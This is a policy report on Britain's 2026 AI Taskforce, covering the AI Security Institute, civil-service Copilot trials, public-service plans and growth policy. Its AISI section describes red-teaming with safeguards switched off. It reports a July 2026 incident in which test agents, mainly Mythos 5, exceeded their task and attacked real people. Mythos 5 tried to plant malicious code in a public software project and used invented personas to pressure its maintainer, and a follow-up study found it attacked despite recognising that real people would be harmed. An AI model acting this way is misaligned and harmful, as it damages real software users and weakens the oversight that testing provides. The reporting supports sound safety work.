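When the Cabinet Office announced the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, it claimed that AI would be "at the very centre of government" for the first time. Hogarth's earlier role casts doubt on this. As chair of the 2023 taskforce, he reported to the Prime Minister three years before Vallance did. He also had more authority on paper, because Sunak's government said that he and his unit could make decisions for themselves. The 2026 announcement does not say this about Vallance.

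Several other people had worked on AI from Downing Street. Laura Gilbert founded No.10's data science team in September 2020 and ran it until January 2025. While there, she created i.AI and a programme that gave civil servants around 1,500 hours of free technical training, according to OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI long before he became AISI's director.

Starmer also had AI advisers. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) describes a team across No.10 and DSIT, led by an adviser who reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Clifford's successor, Jade Leung, also reported to both and divided her time between No.10 and AISI, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

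So the centre of government has had people working on AI for years, but DSIT was responsible for AI policy as a whole.

| | End of 2023 | Early 2025 | After July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI strategy | DSIT | DSIT | OPMC |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office | DSIT | OPMC |
| i.AI | Cabinet Office | DSIT | DCMS |
| Testing of frontier models | DSIT | DSIT | OPMC |
| AI minister | Did not attend Cabinet | Did not attend Cabinet | Attends Cabinet |

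The Taskforce brings together AI strategy, adoption and testing, but DSIT had housed all three since 2024, along with i.AI's engineers. Burnham moved most of this work to the centre of government without i.AI, which has gone elsewhere.

The minister's place at Cabinet is new, though the technology secretary had been a full member of the Cabinet, with AI as a large part of the job. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) notes that Britain follows France and Canada among the G7 countries in creating a senior post for AI.

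The government's claim is therefore fair as a description of the organisation in charge of AI, but it would be wrong to take it to mean that earlier Prime Ministers left the subject to a department. Sunak made AI safety a personal cause and invited other governments to a summit about it. At least during the autumn of the summit, the subject was arguably about as central as it could be.

### What AISI does

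AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It is best known for testing frontier models before companies release them, which Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, compare to crash-testing a car. They also report that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic gave it this access so that AISI could look for weaknesses before anyone built the models into essential infrastructure.

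To test hacking ability, for example, AISI builds a cyber range, a simulated network resembling a real company's or government's. It gives an AI agent a task on the range, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets it work alone through many steps. The companies let AISI switch off some of the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyber-attacks, because a low score might otherwise mean only that the model refused to try. The testers can then see how much harm the model could do if someone got round the filters.

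As a separate job, testers try to get a model to give dangerous help despite its safeguards, then tell the company what worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Non-profit organisations in several countries also use AISI's testing software.

AISI can study open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But by the time AISI can test an open-weight model, it is usually too late to restrict access, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

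AISI depends on companies' goodwill to test closed models. It cannot make them share a model, fix the problems it finds or delay a release. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, according to Parallel Parliament. The exchange does not prove that Anthropic was reckless, since companies often fix what testers find, and testers can usually find some way round a model's safeguards given enough time.

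The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made much the same point in November, saying that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or prevail when it disagrees with a company about whether something is safe. A year earlier, a peer had asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd sidestepped the question, replying for the government that AISI was committed to rigorous research and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems.

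AISI has not publicly asked for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offered to help companies agree on technical standards and said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". This is sensible, since AISI needs an invitation to do its work. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

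The companies also compete with AISI for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been very good at bringing technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. People probably join partly because they can examine every leading company's models rather than just one company's. But senior people do leave. Leung gave up her full-time post in September. Geoffrey Irving, once AISI's chief scientist, had co-founded an organisation called Resolution by the time he gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October.

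### The test of July 2026

The Cabinet Office announced AISI's move to the centre of government on 24 July 2026. The next day, AI agents in an AISI test began to act against real people, which AISI did not notice for three days.

The test compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 actions in 10 of those runs that went beyond what the agents were supposed to do. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project, apparently as a step towards solving its task. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

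On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff spotted unusual traffic leaving its systems, and they stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as many testers did, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also switched off the companies' filters, so the public could not have used the models in that form.

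AISI openly acknowledged its own mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve without going outside the range, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

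AISI (2026) published a second account on 23 October, about why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Its researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which would be the kindest explanation for its behaviour, but gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

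Järviniemi and colleagues warn that bad reasons of this kind could make models harder to monitor. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This seems right, since an attack on software can harm its owner whatever the attacker believes. The researchers found similar but less marked problems in other companies' models.

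AISI has since tightened its network controls and added monitoring that can stop a run. It is a little surprising that the cyber ranges, where agents practise attacks, lacked the fine-grained network controls that AISI already used in all its other tests. But an organisation that tests dangerous models will sometimes have accidents, and the alternative to testing is to learn what the models do after millions of people have them.

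### Closer to the Prime Minister

The case for moving AISI to the centre is that its warnings are only useful if someone acts on them. AISI cannot order a company or a department to do anything, so it needs ministers to listen. Burnham does seem to listen. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the day after he received a letter from AISI, he quoted it to a committee of MPs. AISI already had a route to the Prime Minister under Starmer, through Leung, but that depended on one person holding two jobs.

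The argument against this arrangement is that AISI is now in the same office as a unit whose job is to get more people using AI. Suppose the Taskforce is about to announce that a hundred hospitals will use a certain model, and AISI discovers that a stranger can trick the model into revealing patients' records. Narayan is responsible for both the announcement and AISI. He could do damage just by asking AISI to hold its report until after the launch, and its director, a civil servant in the same office, might find that hard to refuse. There is no sign that anything like this has happened.

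The conflict already existed at DSIT, which also promoted AI and where Ilott was responsible for both AISI and the department's work on AI opportunities. The move makes it more acute because a critical report would now embarrass the Prime Minister's own unit rather than a department. Leung's posts in both bodies could help if she makes sure the Taskforce hears about problems early, but they also make the two bodies harder to tell apart.

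AI companies are probably a greater threat to AISI's independence. If a company dislikes what AISI publishes about one model, it can give AISI less time to test the next. The government also wants these companies to invest in Britain. Cavanaugh and Singer argue, correctly, that early access to models is itself valuable for national security and growth. This gives ministers another reason not to upset the companies that grant it. A legal right to test models would do more for AISI's independence than moving it back out of the centre of government.

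The physical transfer has been slow. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, still describes AISI as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham closed the department.

It is also unclear who oversees AISI when something goes wrong. After the July test, it investigated itself, reported the incident to GitHub (the website that hosted the software project) and published two accounts. It also said it intended to have METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover. AISI deserves credit for these steps, but they were voluntary. Britain has no general law requiring AI developers or testers to report such incidents.

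Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI that summer. He asked for one in July and waited almost two months for a date, which fell in a recess when his members were away. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) wrote to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." AISI was dealing with a reorganisation and a security incident in those weeks, which may explain the delay. De Zoete was on the committee's list of witnesses five weeks after the letter.

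Britain already keeps some investigators independent inside a ministry with other interests. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch belongs to the Department for Transport, which also wants the aviation industry to grow. But the law makes its inspectors independent in their investigations and requires them to publish their findings, so a transport secretary cannot hold back a report because it would be bad for an airline. AISI has no such protection, but ministers could give it some without waiting for legislation by publishing rules on who sees its findings before release and whether anyone outside AISI may delay them.

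## AI in public services: what the Taskforce took over

When the Taskforce began, most of the AI in central government did office work, such as summarising documents, drafting emails and taking meeting notes. In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies and found that 32 were using AI, usually for one or two purposes. General-purpose tools then spread quickly. By the end of 2024, twelve organisations were each trying out at least 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In April 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, gave all its staff a free version. By 2026 most departments probably used AI in some way, so it matters more what they used it for and whether it helped.

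### The government's own tools

i.AI, the engineering team that moved to DCMS in July, built several tools for civil servants. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* described three of them in early 2025: Redbox, Consult and Parlex.

Redbox summarised documents that officials uploaded and answered questions about them. It searched the documents for relevant passages and passed these to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This reduces errors because the model works from those passages instead of relying on its training. More than 1,000 people in the Cabinet Office and DSIT used Redbox. Copilot applies the same method to a user's Microsoft files, so the government could soon buy much of what it had built.

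Consult and Parlex are more specialised. Parlex helps officials responsible for a bill to plan its passage through Parliament. Consult sorts the responses to public consultations into themes, and the government says it does this a thousand times faster than human analysts. It is harder to make sure that the software has not merged two different objections or missed an unusual one. Departments need to do this because courts can overturn a decision if ministers did not properly consider the responses.

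The Institute for Government thought that such tools could help ministers challenge their officials, since a minister could learn about a new subject in minutes. It also saw a danger that ministers would pick up superficial talking points and become attached to them. Officials have a similar problem if they let a model write the first draft of their advice. The draft may favour one political principle over another, and the minister may never learn that there was a choice to make.

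### Plans for front-line services

In August 2025, Peter Kyle announced new products in fields such as justice, education and health, under a programme that Starmer sponsored. *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2025) described the programme as a portfolio approach with a "test and learn culture", in which departments try many ideas and expand those that work.

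In January 2026 the government announced a more ambitious project, an AI assistant to help people use national government services. The London Weekly's *UK government taps top British AI talent to transform public services* named Anthropic as the partner and job seekers as the first users. The assistant would suggest suitable jobs and give career advice, and nobody would have to use it. The government expected to start a pilot later that year.

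The NHS had larger plans. About two weeks before the Taskforce's launch, it announced "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence tools" to speed up care and cut waiting times, according to *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, 2026). The rollout was part of a £10 billion programme. The NHS had already tried Copilot with more than 30,000 staff, and in October 2025 the government said the tool saved them an average of 43 minutes a day. That figure relied on the staff's own estimates, and the same reliance is the main weakness of the civil service trials.

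### Three studies of Copilot

The government has published three detailed studies of Copilot in the civil service, based on trials run between late 2024 and early 2025. Two of the departments studied also took part in the largest trial, so the studies partly overlap.

The Government Digital Service's (GDS) *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in which 20,000 government employees had Copilot licences for three months. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey about how much time Copilot saved them each day, with options from less than five minutes to more than an hour. GDS took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Of the respondents, 17% noticed no clear saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

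Ministers widely publicised the time savings from the trial. Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* (2025) repeated the claim that they were equal to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. That is roughly what 20,000 people would save at 13 days each, assuming a 230-day working year. The claim therefore seems to assume that everyone with a licence saved as much time as those who answered the survey.

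The people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used it, while about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who did not answer saved no time, the average saving falls to about nine minutes a day. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes.

The same article gave the example of DWP's work coaches using AI to personalise their advice to job seekers. But DWP gave Jobcentre staff no Copilot licences during its trial. The coaches presumably used another tool, in which case their experience is not evidence about Copilot.

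The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on the GDS study by including people without Copilot. DWP had given 3,549 licences to head-office staff. Its evaluators surveyed all of them and got 1,716 replies, and got another 2,535 from a survey of 9,300 similar colleagues without licences. They compared the two groups using regression, a statistical method, to adjust for known differences, including people's jobs and enthusiasm for AI. They chose their main tests before collecting data, so they could not pick the results that looked best.

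They estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Users also scored about half a point higher than non-users on seven-point scales for job satisfaction and quality of work. All of these results were self-reported. Licences went to people who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured their work beforehand. Volunteers may already have been quicker with computers, and regression can only partly correct for that.

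The 19 minutes is also hard to interpret. It appears to be an average across eight routine tasks rather than a total for the day, since the savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) were each larger. Eight tasks at 19 minutes each would total more than two and a half hours. Yet only 30% of surveyed users, when asked directly, said Copilot saved them more than one hour a day.

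The third study is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department, now part of BIST, asked its 1,000 Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, and 300 returned usable diaries. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

The analysts then made two corrections that the other studies did not. They counted time as lost when someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. These corrections changed the average result for generating images from 1.5 hours saved per task to half an hour lost. The saving on editing documents fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, while drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours.

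Because people are poor at judging how long their own work takes, the department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
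| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

The observed test had only 11 participants, so its results are little more than anecdotes, as the department acknowledged. But they are a reason for some caution about the diaries, in which people thought Copilot saved them about 12 minutes per email, compared with 13 seconds in the test.

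The department concluded that Copilot saved time on most tasks but found no "robust evidence" that this made anyone more productive. Colleagues without licences did not notice any improvement in those who had them.

### Why the studies differ

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. GDS and DWP asked people how much time they saved. The business department also asked whether the saved time led to more or better work. Some of its staff used the time for a lunchtime walk, which benefits the department only if they work better afterwards, while others spent it on strategy or training. At DWP, 89% of those who saved time said they used it for other work, but nobody checked what that work achieved.

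None of the three studies counted output, such as the number of letters answered or cases closed. The business department acknowledged that productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation and that it had collected little data on it, so its failure to find a gain does not show that there was none.

It also missed a good opportunity to run a proper experiment. It had already done the hardest part by giving about 300 of its licences to staff picked at random. It could have picked another 300 at random to go without, and asked managers to rate the work of both groups without telling them who had Copilot.

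The models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the poor marks for slides and spreadsheets are probably out of date. How officials use the time they save is a separate question.

### Old systems, scarce skills and missed deadlines

Many of the obstacles to using AI in government are older than the technology. In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who check whether the government spends money well, reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were "legacy" systems, meaning outdated and often hard to maintain. Of the 72 that posed the highest risk, 21 had no funding for repairs.

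Old systems matter for AI because they hold the data. A DWP tool that explains to a claimant why their payment has changed, for example, would need their earnings, rent and past payments. If the rent is in an old database that no other software can read, an official has to look it up by hand, and the tool saves hardly any time. If two databases hold different addresses for the claimant, the tool may give a clear and confident answer that is wrong.

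The committee also found that about half the digital jobs advertised in civil service recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. It worried that a few large companies would dominate the supply of AI to government. By January 2025, departments had published only 33 records under the transparency standard for algorithms, so the public could not see most of the algorithms they were using.

On 18 May 2026 Emran Mian, then DSIT's permanent secretary, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about progress on six of its recommendations. His *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026) gives new dates for five of them.

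| Recommendation | Original deadline | Position in May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for repairing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Make it easier to buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Report on closing the skills gap | March 2026 | Done |
| Strengthen digital leadership (two recommendations) | June 2026 | December 2026 |

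Mian said DSIT still meant to carry out every recommendation in full. He said measuring the cost of old systems had been delayed because it took time to put enough people and money in place. He also mentioned "considerable change" in how the government organised its AI and digital work. The explanation is reasonable, but three of the deadlines had passed almost four months before he wrote.

Some of the work was useful. DSIT and the Treasury wanted to stop departments from spending repair money on other things, and departments were to report every six months on what the money had achieved. Mian also pointed to an AI purchasing system that gave departments access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized companies. This partly answers the worry about large companies, although it does not show how much business the smaller ones get. Hospital managers and department heads also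 need to know which suppliers' products work.

In June, the leaders of GDS still saw much work ahead, judging by the headline of Civil Service World's *There's a long way to go* (2026), which reports their remarks at a technology event.

Burnham closed DSIT nine weeks after Mian's letter, so other departments had to take on Mian's promises. It is unclear whether they met the September deadline or will meet the later ones. The reorganisation is unlikely to have helped, since the officials responsible were changing departments at the time. The Taskforce's tools will depend on the repaired systems, but GDS and the Treasury have more control over the repairs than the Taskforce does.

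### Romeo's Frontier Teams

Dame Antonia Romeo, rather than Vallance or Narayan, set out the clearest new plan for AI in public services since July. She presented it in the Cabinet Secretary's annual lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026, with Burnham and Haigh in the audience.

Romeo (2026) began *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* with a story from her first days as a civil servant, in 2000, to show how rules can end up serving no purpose. Her office had a table and six chairs with arms. The next day the facilities team apologised for mistaking her grade, and by the evening she had four chairs without arms. She said the civil service of the future "must look very different from the Service of today".

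Romeo's main proposal on AI was to set up small Frontier Teams inside departments. In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) says they would have explicit permission to rethink how a service works, including the processes behind it, rather than just automating existing tasks. Romeo made "appropriate guardrails" the overriding principle.

Unlike the Taskforce, a Frontier Team would already belong to the department it wanted to change, and would know its staff and systems. But it would depend on the department's managers, who may not want their work redesigned. If the Taskforce backed the teams when managers obstructed them, the two could help each other. It is not yet clear how they will be connected.

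Tom Loosemore, who worked at GDS in its early days, agreed with almost all of the lecture. He wants the teams to have a mix of skills and the authority to launch what they build. He also wants the government to turn its existing standards on privacy, security and plain English into software that AI tools can build on. Otherwise, he says, departments will get "lots of fast, inconsistent services that nobody can safely run".

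He had tested some of this himself by building a website that tells people when their council collects the bins. The 361 councils that collect bins each publish the dates in their own way. He used AI to gather the data and write all the code, but the finished site runs on ordinary software, which anyone can inspect and which gives the same answer every time. He considers that predictability essential for benefits, tax and health for now, partly for legal reasons.

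Loosemore thinks Romeo paid too little attention to the AI agents that members of the public will use. Many services hold down demand by being so slow or tiresome that people give up. An agent will instead finish the form, chase the reply and lodge the appeal. He expects demand to rise, "sometimes alarmingly", and doubts that most appeals and complaints procedures will survive as they are. People who now miss out on money they are entitled to would gain, but the Treasury would have to pay for it, and the extra spending could easily exceed whatever a department saves by using AI itself.

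The Budget included a new £50 million fund for AI, which Loosemore fears departments will spend piecemeal on chatbots and Copilot licences. The fund is less than 0.2% of the £26 billion the government spends on digital technology each year. It could pay for a good number of small teams, but not to replace many of the old systems they will have to work with.

Romeo has also described the civil service as standing on a "burning platform". The Institute for Government responded in *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* that such a warning requires urgent reform. Romeo's talk of guardrails and her permission to experiment will mean little until a department has rebuilt a service that many people use.

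### Errors, accountability and jobs

Language models sometimes state false things convincingly, and in the business department's trial 22% of those who kept diaries noticed Copilot doing so. Officials usually respond that a person checks the result. DWP's users generally did check, and saw this as part of being professional, but one found that checking took so long that doing the task by hand would have been better. People are also likely to check less as the tools improve and mistakes become rarer, so the remaining mistakes may get through.

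Rights groups have been more concerned about older systems used to help decide who gets money. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal DWP analysis of software used to detect possible fraud in applications for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It found that the software flagged people of some ages and nationalities more often than others, and also found differences by disability and marital status. DWP replied in December 2024 that the system was still reasonable and proportionate, and that a person always made the final decision.

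This reply is weaker than it sounds, because someone the software wrongly flags may wait longer for money they need, even if an official later approves the claim. An official with a long queue of flagged cases may also trust the flag too readily. DWP could answer the criticism better by regularly publishing how often the software is wrong about each group. Human officials have biases too, though, and these are much harder to measure.

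The law is fairly clear about who is responsible when a person makes a decision. Romeo reminded her audience of the Carltona principle, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's. Software is not an official, but Parliament has sometimes legislated for decisions made by computer. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. In 1998, such computers followed fixed rules, so an official could explain each result by pointing to the rule. With a language model, the official may be legally responsible for a decision that nobody can fully explain, even to a claimant who needs an explanation to appeal.

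The planned assistant for job seekers avoids some of this because it gives advice rather than making decisions. Bad advice can still do harm, for instance if someone turns down a job because the assistant wrongly told them they would lose their benefits. The government will need to say who will put such harm right.

Jobs are the other main worry. Some of DWP's Copilot users feared that the software would eventually replace people. Starmer said in March 2025 that nobody should spend their time on work that AI could do better and faster to the same standard. Prospect, a union for civil service specialists, replied that its members were not hostile to reform but that the government should carry it out in partnership with them. The Institute for Government is concerned about how junior officials will learn their subject, because they now do so by gathering and summarising evidence, the tasks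 that AI does best. It suggests keeping some of this work for them, or training them more like apprentices.

Ministers have mostly replied that AI frees staff for more valuable work. That may well be true, but it makes savings harder to promise. If officials spend their extra 13 days a year on other tasks, the wage bill stays the same and the benefit has to come from better services. To spend less, the government has to employ fewer people or pay for fewer hours, and the unions are right to ask which it intends.

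## Growth and business adoption: the economic half of the remit

The Taskforce's other aim, economic growth, depends mostly on private companies, which are even harder for a government to direct than hospitals or councils. For this work, the Taskforce inherited a plan by Matt Clifford and several schemes that other parts of government run.

### What Starmer's government left

Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 made 50 recommendations on computing power, data and skills, the use of AI by the state and by businesses, and support for British AI companies. Clifford argued in it that Britain could hardly achieve Starmer's goal of the highest sustained growth in the G7 without AI. The Spending Review that June gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the plan in full, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

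Much of the early effort went into computing. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a one-year progress update, lists five AI Growth Zones, £2 billion for computing power and up to £500 million for investing in British AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* that the government added a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and £200 million to encourage adoption in June 2026. A new supercomputer is due in 2030.

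The Growth Zones are in north-east England, Scotland, north Wales, south Wales and Culham. The government speeds up planning and permits there, and companies pay for the data centres. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, defended the zones before MPs on 8 July, 12 days before Burnham took office. In his evidence, published in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he said the zones had brought in more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money. He also said that mayors, councils and universities had designed them around local industries, such as chipmaking in south Wales. But companies often announce investments years before they build anything. Two weeks after the hearing, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that the thousands of jobs promised to the north-east had not arrived.

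The Sovereign AI Fund, which opened in April 2026 with about £500 million, works like a state-owned venture capital firm. It buys shares in British AI companies and gives some of them computing time. BusinessCloud reported that James Wise, a venture capitalist, would chair the unit that runs it. The *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* lists Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, as the fund's first investment. By June the fund had made three investments and given computing time to six companies, according to *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. At the end of August it opened a £100 million competition for British companies with products that could improve public services or security (*100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). In November it invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London. This is a reasonable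 pace for a new fund, but most start-ups fail and the successful ones take years to grow, so it is too early to judge its choices.

### Electricity, and who will use the data centres

Data centres need a great deal of electricity, which in Britain is expensive and hard to get. Cavanaugh and Singer put industrial prices at three times the American level. They add that the government admits some data centres face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that Microsoft withdrew from a major AI data centre in Essex after delays in securing power threatened the timetable.

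Healey responded on Budget day, 28 October, with conditions for developers. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) contains five tests, on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. "Strategic" data centres that pass them get help with planning and a faster grid connection. To pass the test on bills, a developer should cover any energy costs it creates, so that households do not have to. To pass the environmental test, a data centre should use at most 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, with the rest going mainly on cooling.

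The government thinks Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), which also notes that the covenant does not define "strategic". A developer therefore cannot yet be sure whether the offer applies to its site.

Developers have proposed at least 6 gigawatts of capacity in Scotland alone, according to *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), but Britain may not have enough customers for what is planned. Koopman cites a Science Works analysis that found that only 13% of the capacity planned across Britain was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". Some developers may have tenants they have not named, but if demand is low, faster connections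 will achieve less than ministers hope. Developers without customers may also be holding places in the queue that others could use, though the covenant asks for "credible commitments" for the grid capacity that a developer requests, which might discourage this.

Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, objects that the covenant cannot be enforced. A company that can manage without the government's help is indeed free to ignore the tests. The covenant's influence therefore depends on how long the queue is, and will weaken if the government shortens it.

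### "Every postcode" and dependence on American companies

Burnham has so far changed the reasons for these schemes more than the schemes themselves. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) has a chapter called "Good growth in every postcode" and promises cheaper electricity to "reindustrialise the country". No.10 North has taken over responsibility for local growth policy, partly from the Treasury, and *Machinery of Government changes* calls it "the dominant driver of the UK's economy". The Taskforce therefore shares its growth aim with No.10 North, which is also in the OPMC and has a stronger claim to that aim.

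At the July hearing, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, mentioned a Financial Times report that DSIT officials were mostly terrified of Burnham's plan to devolve powers. Narayan said such anonymous briefings were usually inaccurate, and that the Growth Zones were already a form of devolution because local leaders had drawn up the bids.

Byrne also asked about another report in the same newspaper, that Burnham's team was worried about a US-centric approach to AI and its "unfettered tech boosterism". He noted that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. Narayan avoided commenting on the incoming team, but he gave the fullest account yet from a minister of how Britain might depend less on the United States.

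He described a "ladder" for Britain. It should first get enough of what it cannot make, so he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. It should then buy from more suppliers, so that no single company has too much power over it. British companies should try to lead only in a few fields, including drug discovery, cyber-security and chips for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). He did not want to spend large public sums on a British rival to the leading language models.

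This is a sensible strategy for a medium-sized country, but an expensive one in the short run. By Narayan's figures, chips account for 70% to 75% of the value of a data centre, and foreign companies make them. If the £28 billion for the Growth Zones divides the same way, about £20 billion of it will go abroad. Narayan accepted this for now, because British companies cannot build AI for the NHS or the armed forces without computers to run it on. He hoped Britain would be making chips for its own data centres in three to five years.

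Byrne put to Narayan Baroness Kidron's argument that the zones mainly benefit American companies, which get cut-price electricity. Narayan defended the zones as the foundation for everything else but did not address the discount. Someone has to pay for it, even if it never appears as public spending. The covenant's test on bills may be partly a response to this concern.

Many in the industry want the government to go much further. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that British technology bosses had asked for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, about 40 times the Sovereign AI Fund's original budget. In an open letter, they said Britain risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Some of them presumably hope to win the contracts. Two days before the Budget, technology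 bosses gave another warning about dependence on foreign giants and called for a comprehensive strategy (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*).

Cavanaugh and Singer are closer to Narayan. They argue that specialised British companies, such as Fractile, give the country something to offer America and China in return for their technology. This leverage would take time to build. The United States has no reason to release a model because of a start-up in Bristol, but it might if American data centres came to rely on the start-up's chips.

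### The October package

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced its AI spending in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but gave no overall total. EconoTimes calculated in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) that the items below, excluding the last, add up to £621 million.

| Item | £ million | Who holds the money |
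| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | 120 | AISI, in the OPMC |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | A new independent non-profit |
| Monitoring of diseases, and medicines against them | 65 | Unclear |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Unclear |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Unclear |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Sovereign AI Unit, assigned to BIST |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | 60 | Sovereign AI Unit, assigned to BIST |
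| Local AI partnerships | 30 | Unclear; partly for regions with mayors |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 over three years | Unclear; previously DSIT |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | Unclear; probably BIST |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | Unclear |
| Research on AI and jobs | 10 a year | Unclear |

Two-thirds of the £621 million is for security. The Treasury argued that AI will bring growth only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand attacks, and that security gives investors confidence. This argument has some merit, but the £120 million for AISI will not help a small manufacturer decide which software to buy.

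The Sovereign AI Fund will use its extra £60 million partly to expand into robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). This fits Burnham's talk of reindustrialisation, as does the choice of Edinburgh for chip design and Manchester for a new centre of excellence.

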